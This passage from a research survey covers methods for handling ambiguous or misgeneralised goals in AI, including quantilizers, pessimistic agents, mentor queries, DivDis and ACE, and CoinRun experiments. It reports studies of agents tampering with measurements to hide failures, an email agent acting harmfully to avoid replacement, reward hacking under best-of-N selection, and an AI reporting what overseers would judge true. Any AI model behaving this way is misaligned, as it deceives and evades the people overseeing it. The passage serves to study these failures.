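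Because the agent keeps only a fraction q of the distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is a harm that the utility function leaves out, and c(a) is never negative, then

E[c(a)] for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c(a)] under γ.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, states that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. Suppose one in a thousand of the trades people make would crash the market, and those trades have the highest expected profit. A 0.1-quantilizer would then crash the market 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time, and a maximiser every time.

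The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* connects this with ambiguous goals. It splits the true value of an action into the explicit utility U and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and costs at most k on average under γ, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

E[U] − k/q.

The candidate goals here are all those that fit the budget k, and the quantilizer plans for the worst of them. In one respect this is more realistic than listing goals, since designers may have some idea of how much harm ordinary behaviour does even if they can't name the harms. No other strategy achieves a higher E[U] with the same limit on hidden harm.

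The guarantee depends on the random choice. An agent that maximises U plus a bonus for being ordinary usually picks one action, and all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Armstrong's penalty for untypical worlds has this weakness even in its repaired form.

The guarantee also fails if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Then only pure imitation has a lower bound, because a quantilizer might skip the ordinary actions whose hidden benefits offset large hidden harms. *When to use quantilization* considers this assumption about the hidden part right for a fully general, autonomous task, where actions can have complex effects far into the future. It leaves open whether quantilizers suit any important narrower tasks.

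Some of the limits MIRI reports are also serious. Quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of γ and do badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes a fresh choice at each of ten steps, it could follow a particular harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as often as people would. However, quantilizers may avoid a standard problem with agents that aim for "good enough". Building a maximiser is often a good way for such agents to reach their target. A quantilizer will rarely build one if γ gives that action very little probability.

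The budget k measures how much hidden harm people's actions did in the circumstances they were in, so a change of world model could undermine it. If the agent learns of actions that nobody has taken, γ gives them no probability and the agent won't use them. But a familiar action can have a new effect. For example, leaving a parcel at the right end was harmless until someone turned half of that end into a cupboard, and the action would still count as ordinary under γ.

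### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts cautiously when it is unsure which world it is in. The agent starts with a prior over a large set of world models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. Two models can predict exactly the same observations but different rewards, so the agent's uncertainty about the world includes uncertainty about its goal.

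The agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they have more than a fraction β of the total. If M^β is this set and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν, the agent follows

π^β = argmax over π of min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν).

The cut-off can prevent the paralysis in the parcel example. Suppose R₀, R₁ and R₂ have probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. With β = 0.95, the robot drops R₂ and uses the bay, but with β = 0.995 it has to include R₂ and does nothing.

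Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a *mentor*, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of letting the mentor act falls to zero.

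Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model. The proof imagines a twin of the true world in which everything is the same until E happens, after which the reward is zero for ever. The number c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, both models make identical predictions, so no observation can make the twin less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays in M^β and the agent expects nothing from any plan that causes E.

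Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, so the theorem is attractive for an agent whose concepts may outgrow theirs. But it can require extreme pessimism. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the theorem guarantees nothing at β = 0.999 and needs β = 0.99999 to guarantee a probability of 99%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor choose the actions for a while, which in practice could make w much larger.

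The theorem protects against novel events, good or bad. A robot in a warehouse where nobody has ever used a fire extinguisher would have the same reason not to use one. The theorem doesn't protect against harms with a precedent. If the mentor once left a parcel in the cupboard by mistake, that event has already happened, and the robot could repeat it. Even with a high β, the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

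The agent is tractable only when its set of models is very simple. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a trainable version. An "adversary" learns a world model that must fit the agent's data almost as well as the best available model, but otherwise gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent trains inside that model. Allowing a looser fit makes the agent more pessimistic. This method replaces an intractable calculation with a search, so the agent's safety depends on the search finding the worrying models.

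### Asking a supervisor

An agent that asks about everything is safe but useless, so researchers try to show that an agent can ask fewer questions without taking more risk. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, and a high product is much harder to achieve than a high average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a mistake at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one.

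Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus the agent's:

Regret = Π μ(mentor's action) − Π μ(agent's action), multiplied over every step.

The first result is that, in general, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions. Knowing the right answer in one region doesn't help the agent in the others, so it has to guess in any region it hasn't asked about. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the agent makes enough of them that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

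The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in a standard technical sense. It also assumes *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's answer for one input works almost as well for a similar input:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The algorithm gives each policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. The agent usually follows a policy drawn according to those weights, but if that policy proposes an action the mentor has never taken on a similar enough input, the agent asks the mentor. Over T steps with n-dimensional inputs, regret shrinks and the number of questions grows, roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) respectively.

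These rates are slow unless the inputs are very simple. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps the agent would ask about 100,000 questions with one-dimensional inputs and about 720,000 with ten-dimensional inputs. Its regret would be about 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient, but not that it would do so soon enough to be useful.

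Because the agent never observes the payoffs, the same behaviour is safe for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The agent therefore comes close to acting acceptably under every reading of its goal without having to list the readings. But local generalisation can fail when a goal splinters, which happens when a better model lets it turn into several goals that disagree. If the robot measures similarity by its old sensor, the bay and the cupboard are identical, so after asking about one it won't ask about the other. Plaut and colleagues require only that some suitable way of representing inputs exists, but the agent still needs a measure of distance that reflects that representation.

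*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in an environment they can't reset. In its example, an agent chooses between two unmarked actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high for ever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low for ever. An agent that can learn only by trying has no safe way to choose. Some earlier theorems avoid this problem by judging the agent only on what it does after its mistakes, so an agent that enters Hell and stays there counts as a success. The new theorem compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place, and shows that the agent's average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

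Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor's answers. If the owner hasn't decided whether the cupboard counts, the owner will still have to decide when the agent asks.

### When an agent should be cautious

One rule discussed under *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* is to let any strong negative reaction to a plan veto it, at least while people don't yet trust the AI. The author agrees with a commenter that this rule can't be permanent, because sometimes every option is bad and doing nothing is clearly worse, for people as well as AIs.

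Armstrong makes a broader criticism in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, arguing that the settings q and β have clear meanings only at their extremes. In between, how well the agent serves the true goal depends on how that goal relates to the stated one, which the designers couldn't specify. In one possible world q might need to be above some threshold, and in another below it. His example is an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether it should press the button depends on whether that would start a launch or cancel one, and a general level of caution doesn't help it decide.

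*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows the trade-off in an experiment with robots, using models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The robot generates N possible actions, predicts a score for the safety and task performance of each, and takes the one with the highest score. This resembles a quantilizer, since no action becomes more than N times as likely as it would be without this selection. As N grows, the method more often picks actions whose scores are too high.

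The researchers fixed N at 75 and tried softer selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring actions. Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely and broke safety rules in 10.3% of runs. Some of the softer settings raised safe completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft one lost most of that gain. The researchers could compare settings because they could check what counted as safe completion, which nobody could do for a goal whose meaning is in dispute.

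Armstrong's alternative is to make the agent's caution depend on the amount of splintering. While all the natural versions of its goal agree, the agent acts normally. When they disagree, it becomes cautious or asks for feedback, and when they disagree a lot, it becomes very cautious. He considers this very close to inverse reward design. The two differ mostly in emphasis, since Armstrong assumes a known reward defined on uncertain features, while inverse reward design assumes the true reward is unknown.

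Whether this makes the robot cautious at the right moments depends on how one measures splintering. The formula in *Reward splintering for AI design* gives R₀ and R₁, weighted equally, a splintering of 2.5, because their best separate scores average 6.5 while the best score on the mixture is 4. Adding R₂ lowers these figures to about 4.7 and 3, and the splintering to about 1.7. By this measure, the robot should become less cautious just when the worst-case rule requires it to stop. The measure falls because R₂ happens to favour the cupboard, which already had the best average. Someone has to decide whether caution should depend on the average loss or the worst one.

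Holtman raised a more basic objection in his comments on Armstrong's original post. Machine learning already has many measures of uncertainty and many ways to respond to it, such as slowing down or asking a supervisor. He thought these were great for suppressing all kinds of failures, but that anyone who expected them to detect every bad situation in advance would be disappointed. Armstrong replied that detection would be only part of the process and a matter of degree. This reply is reasonable for mistakes that people can correct, but it doesn't answer the objection for an irreversible mistake that the agent fails to notice, because the agent would never become cautious.

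The same dependence on detection appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to language models that generate N responses and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. The method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty.

This works as long as the uncertainty is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, so that the cautious reward doesn't exceed the true reward. An unusual response that exploits a flaw in the reward model then loses its advantage. But a typical response to an ambiguous instruction isn't penalized. If a user asks an assistant to "clean up the customer list", and half of users mean correcting it while half mean deleting old entries, both kinds of response could be typical, so neither would be penalized.

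### Training against the worst case

Developers can also build caution into training, before the agent has settled on a goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent trained in environments that, with rare exceptions, reward an unintended goal as well as the intended one. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so an agent can ignore the exceptions and still do nearly as well as possible.

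Their alternative minimises the largest *regret*, which here means the shortfall from the best possible reward in a given environment θ:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

During training, an adversary looks for environments where the agent's regret is high. If the agent pursues the wrong goal, its regret is high where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so the adversary gives it more of those environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if these environments are rare enough, ordinary training can allow a policy that pursues the wrong goal whenever the two conflict. But if training comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy is within ε of the best possible for the intended goal, whatever mix of those environments it later meets.

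They tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earned almost as much reward as going to the cheese. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training mazes usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key made sense. They varied the share of revealing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the mouse only on revealing mazes.

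Ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to be revealing to produce the intended goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest method combined an adversary that could edit mazes with an exact calculation of the best possible reward, and it was robust in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing. In the key task, however, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from experience. If training contained no revealing mazes, the adversary could help only if its edits could create some.

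This is good evidence that a search for worst cases can use rare information about the goal. But minimising regret would not settle what to do when that information is missing. For the parcel robot's candidate goals, it would recommend the cupboard, whose largest regret is 5, over the bay (6) and doing nothing (10). Adding R₂ doesn't change those figures, so the robot keeps working, but it takes the action that scores −2 under R₁.

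Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward signal is reliable in the revealing mazes, where the cheese is away from the corner. In these mazes the agent gets its reward for reaching the cheese, so the training data already shows which goal is intended, and the adversary only has to show the agent such mazes more often. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these cases, and suggest that future work treat the true goal as underspecified there.

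## Tests of whether a learner can find the intended goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method relied on a few training mazes that showed which goal the designers wanted. Real training data may contain no such examples. In a *complete spurious correlation*, the intended feature and an unintended one always occur together, so more labels of the same kind won't help a learner tell them apart. The learner can then, at most, produce the intended goal as one of several candidates. To select it, the learner needs further information, usually from a person. Researchers have tested both steps with video games, pictures and, more recently, language models.

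### What agents learn in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In one, the CoinRun agent learned to run right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, so its skills carried over to the new levels even though it was pursuing the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this result to explain the problem.

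The failure is easy to fix if some training levels separate the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more varied training levels. In a maze where the cheese was originally in the top-right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

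Without such examples, the result depends on which feature the learner picks up more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the runs they counted. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things, and the training data contained no information about that.

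Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

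The order of training also mattered. Agents continued to value features of their first target after training on a second one. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second target's new features. This resembles Armstrong's worry about an AI that learns to count red objects before it can see shape. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Designers could use it to predict when an agent is likely to learn the wrong goal, but they would still need a way to teach it the right one.

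An agent's learned goal is also not always clear. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to get the coin.

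### Training classifiers to disagree

Ordinary training returns one goal and does not reveal the alternatives. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced *DivDis*, a method that searches for several. Its running example is a set of labelled photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both get every label right, but they disagree about a cow in a desert. The method therefore also needs unlabelled photos that include some cases like that.

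DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called *heads*. Every head has to match the labels on the labelled photos. On the unlabelled ones, training pushes the heads towards giving statistically independent answers, so that knowing one head's answer tells you nothing about the other's. The measure of dependence is the mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) · log(p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))), summed over every pair of answers a and b,

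which is zero when the answers are independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over outright opposition because a head that always contradicts another on new photos may still be using the same feature.

A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In one image task, a single label was enough.

One test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. In this version, every labelled bird was on the matching background. Researchers usually score this task by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because a classifier that uses the background can still do well on average. DivDis got 82.4% on its worst combination, while a pair of networks trained separately in the usual way got 34.8%, so training several networks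 and hoping they differ is a poor substitute for DivDis.

*D-BAT*, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, asks for more disagreement. It trains one classifier normally, then trains a second to match the same labels while contradicting the first on every new picture. If p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to answer 0, and so on, the penalty for agreeing about a picture is

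−log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)).

The penalty is about 1.7 if both classifiers give answer 1 a probability of 0.9, and about 0.2 if the second instead gives answer 0 a probability of 0.9.

### How often the concepts come apart

Both methods make an implicit assumption about how often the competing concepts disagree on the new data. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, make it explicit with the *mix rate*, the share of new examples on which this happens. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unlabelled photos show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, so the mix rate is 10%. If cows and camels are equally common, DivDis pushes its heads to disagree on about 500 photos, and D-BAT pushes for all 1,000. Both therefore penalise the pair of classifiers that the designers want, one for animals and one for backgrounds, because these disagree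 on only 100.

ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, asks for disagreement only where it is most plausible. The designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. Two classifiers can disagree in two ways, (0, 1) and (1, 0). For each way, the algorithm ranks the unlabelled photos by how likely the current classifiers are to disagree like that, and takes the top k. With 1,000 photos and a bound of 10%, k is 50 for each way. Training then makes the classifiers more confident in those disagreements by minimising

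(1/k) · Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)], summed over the top k photos for (0, 1),

plus the matching term for (1, 0). The other 900 photos don't enter this *top-k loss*, so the classifiers are free to agree about them. In practice the algorithm does this on small batches of photos and raises the bound gradually from zero.

| Method | What it asks for on new data | Mix rate it suits |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | 50%, if both answers are equally common |
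| D-BAT | Disagreement about everything | 100% |
| ACE | Disagreement about at least a chosen share | Any rate at or above that share |

The disagreement rate that suits DivDis falls when one answer is rare. If each concept applies to only 10% of the photos, independent answers disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the right pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss under ACE, provided the bound isn't above the true rate. This property is useful but weak, because other pairs may score just as well. Ordinary training has it too, since the right classifiers fit the labelled data perfectly.

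They tested the three methods on six sets of images and text with complete correlations, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, but its performance fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. DivDis and D-BAT peaked at 50% and 100%, as the theory predicts. The scoring used the correct test labels to match classifiers to concepts, so it measured whether the intended concept was among the candidates but did not test how a user would recognise it.

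A designer who doesn't know the mix rate can try several bounds and compare the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true rate. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on realistic ones, but the researchers chose their cut-off using the true rates and test results, which a user would not have. Daniels and colleagues list sensitivity to this bound as one of the method's two fundamental limitations.

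### ACE in CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported using ACE to solve the coin problem. Their agent first learned in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with those from the earlier levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

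A person could then look at two pictures, one that scored highly under each candidate, and pick the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates without help from a person.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
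| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one answer from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the agents' gains above the baseline, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent. Without subtracting the baseline, the ACE agent got the coin in about 21% more levels than the standard agent. Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, because an agent that only moves right runs into more than half of the coins by accident. But the ratio depends heavily on which baseline is used, since the standard agent barely beat it. The improvement would have been three-fold with a baseline of 53% and almost seven-fold with a baseline of 57%.

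The agents' behaviour is better evidence. In one level, the standard agent passes the coin and jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin. The extra training probably explains little of the difference, since it lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with the standard agent's 200 million. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may have been caused by monsters and lava rather than a wrong goal. A comparison with an agent trained on randomly placed coins would have helped to separate the two causes.

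The person supplied only one bit of information, a choice between two options. That was enough because ACE had already narrowed the possible goals to two, and because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. Choosing among 1,000 candidates would take about ten yes-or-no answers, even if each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates. The prudent agent did without this information, but it had an easy compromise because an agent in CoinRun can often pursue both goals.

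In a *Fortune* news report on the company, Kahn (2023) writes that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses better accounts for the new data. That can't have shown which goal was intended here, because the new levels contained no rewards and so fitted both goals equally well. Armstrong and colleagues hoped that a later agent would choose between them itself.

The 2023 paper described ACE as a proprietary algorithm and did not explain how it produced the two candidates, so outsiders could not check that step. Kahn reported that a patent was pending. The 2025 paper gives the full loss function, but only for image and text classifiers, so it does not cover the game-playing agent.

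Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that his company, Aligned AI, was aiming to need none. This matters outside games because a self-driving car can't collect 50 examples of people crossing outside crosswalks before it learns to recognise them as pedestrians. Kahn attributes a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to software that was trained only on pedestrians in crosswalks and failed to recognise a woman crossing elsewhere.

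### Faces, birds and tampered measurements

Aligned AI also released an image test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". In the unlabelled ones, the word and the expression sometimes conflict. The learner has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. Either could be the intended one, since the designers might have wanted a system that reads text.

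The score averages the two classifiers' accuracy on pictures that include equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 75%, because they would get every word and half of the expressions right. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% with a mix rate of 10%.

Holtman commented that the task looked to him like clustering. In principle, a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and find the two that also appear in the labelled data. The two ways of dividing the other two groups between "happy" and "sad" then give the two classifiers. He did not expect this simple version to win, but it shows that the test depends on the pictures falling into distinct groups that match the distinctions people care about.

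ACE makes a similar assumption. Daniels and colleagues explain that its loss pushes the boundary between answers into regions with few examples, which helps if human concepts also have gaps between them. Such gaps are plausible for cars and trucks, but probably less so for "suffering" or "consent".

Another reader asked how the organisers would stop people from cutting the pictures in half and training one classifier on the faces and one on the words. The organisers said they would ask people not to, because that would rely on people's own knowledge of the features. Holtman pointed out that a customer buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that it meant the test as a toy model of monitoring, where software looks for unexpected splintering in systems that engineers have built with their expertise.

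Daniels and colleagues also ran ACE on the original Waterbirds data, which includes some labelled birds on the wrong background. With a bound of 50%, ACE scored 70.9% on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. ACE's lead over DivDis is small compared with the variation in DivDis scores, which was about 8 points between runs. ACE was much better at learning the other concept, the background, which it identified correctly in 90.7% of pictures, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. With a bound of 10%, ACE's score on the worst combination fell to 53.9%, a much larger difference than the one between ACE and DivDis.

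Their most relevant test for AI safety, *measurement tampering detection*, resembles the SmartVault problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A language model learns to predict several measurements of whether something went well, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The measurements are always right in the trusted data, but in the rest of the data an agent has sometimes tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones.

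Probing for evidence of tamper scored best, with 0.985 on the vault task and 0.961 on a task with generated stories. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random real success above a random fake one. ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the vault task. On the stories, it scored lower than probing but clearly higher than the other methods. ACE did not use the untrusted measurements, so it might still be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no trace of failed tampering.

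Nobody had to choose between the two candidate classifiers in this test. The agent tampers only to hide failures, so when the classifiers disagree, the one that reports a failure must be right. But the designers have to know which way the errors go and roughly how common tampering is. About 10% of the successes in the untrusted data were fake, and the bound was also 10%. If an agent tampered once in 10,000 cases, the same setting would train the classifiers to disagree mostly about real successes.

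### Why disagreement is not enough

The other fundamental limitation that Daniels and colleagues describe is that two classifiers can disagree for irrelevant reasons. The classifiers might fit the labelled data but disagree on the new pictures because of some detail that has nothing to do with either concept.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already proved a strong version of this point. Suppose the correct answers for four unlabelled pictures are 0000, and seven classifiers answer 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001. The classifiers are highly diverse, since no two agree on more than two pictures, but none gets more than two right. In general, Benoit and colleagues proved that with n unlabelled pictures, there can be 2n − 1 diverse classifiers that all do no better than guessing.

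Real networks do better than this because their structure and earlier training make some features much easier to use than others, and the easier features are often ones that people notice. Benoit and colleagues tested how far DivDis and D-BAT depend on this structure and training. On realistic images, replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Performance on a standard image-recognition test did not reliably predict which network would work well.

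The best network also depended on the unlabelled pictures. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image network. With another set and the same labelled pictures, the simple network fell to 55.4% and ResNet18 rose to 77.0%. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy also dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from the one that suited each method.

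Generating five candidates instead of two made no meaningful difference. Benoit and colleagues assumed throughout that a perfect judge would pick the best candidate available, so all these failures happened before selection. Asking a person which goal they meant won't help if the intended one isn't among the candidates.

### Choosing how language models generalise

A language model has learned many human concepts from text, so a designer can sometimes just name the one they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just opinions about cheese.

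Before this training, each copy had read documents that gave a different explanation for the preferences. The copy that had read about affordability came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents therefore determined which value each copy learned from the same ambiguous data.

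This clearly demonstrates selection. The same approach also worked on a more serious problem, in which a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent this. Documents explaining the intended behaviour, followed by example conversations, reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Example conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of those examples, though, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

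Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the documents. Models that had read only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, this happened 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% when the rules came with more detailed sub-rules, and 2% when they came with the reasons behind them. Knowing the reason for a rule probably helps a model extend it to cases that the rule's wording doesn't settle. But the designers must be able to state the reason, and the model must have concepts that fit it.

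In other methods, designers specify the trait they don't want. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes instructing a model to show the unwanted trait during training and removing the instruction afterwards. In small experiments, models trained on examples where two traits always occurred together learned mainly the trait that the instruction didn't mention. A single instruction describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented training on three narrow sets of bad examples from causing broader misbehavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights. The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than the instruction did.

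In the experiments that *Selective Generalization* describes, adding a limited set of examples of good behaviour taught the model to do well on those examples but not to behave better in general. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at its task.

All of this assumes that somebody can recognise the intended behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider cases where nobody can. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about temperature but have no measurements of sunshine. As with the SmartVault's reporter, training could produce an AI that reports its best guess about sunshine, or one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true.

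They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. A method might still succeed through luck or a helpful bias in the network. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how an AI works inside.

An ensemble would not solve this problem. Even if it contained both weather reporters, the developers could only choose between them by finding a question the two answer differently and judging which answer was right. The second reporter always gives the answer the developers would judge to be right, so they would tend to pick it. They could install a sunshine recorder to check the answers, but Friedl and colleagues observe that some facts of interest will probably always be inaccessible. The person in CoinRun could tell which answer was right because the coin was on the screen.

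### New data, same world model

The CoinRun and ACE experiments are easier than an ontological crisis, partly because their designers already knew the competing concepts. They put the word on the face and the bird on the water, trained two classifiers because there were two concepts, and scored the result against both. A test by Lee and colleagues comes closer to a situation nobody planned. They trained DivDis on tumour slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another, without building in a rival feature. It got 90.4% right, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods, though it used a few labels from the new slides to choose between its heads.

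The other is that only the inputs changed. A coin in the middle of a level is a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, and the agent still sees it through the same pixels. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes encountered new objects and rewards, and Li and colleagues' models read new documents. Training presumably changed the networks' internal features in all these cases, but in none of these tests did the learner replace its world model with one that lacks the terms used to define its old goal.

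A closer test could build on Armstrong's example of the AI that learned to count red objects. Researchers could train a system on labels while it sees only colour, then have it learn a new model from a sensor that detects shape and material but no colour. They would then check whether the candidate concepts it can express in the new terms include the intended one. ACE might help if someone had recorded the original objects with both sensors, because it could then learn from the old labels again. Without such records, the system would have to translate the goal into the new terms.

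These methods also depend on unlabelled examples in which the concepts no longer occur together. In Armstrong's scenario of an AI that might replace people with smiling robots, no such example exists until the AI builds a smiling robot. Aligned AI acknowledges this in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, and says it ultimately wants a method that can detect the difference between the concepts from a single image, or from one that the AI has only predicted. An AI that used predicted images would rely on its own world model to generate the cases that distinguish its possible goals.

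## Whether different world models share the same concepts

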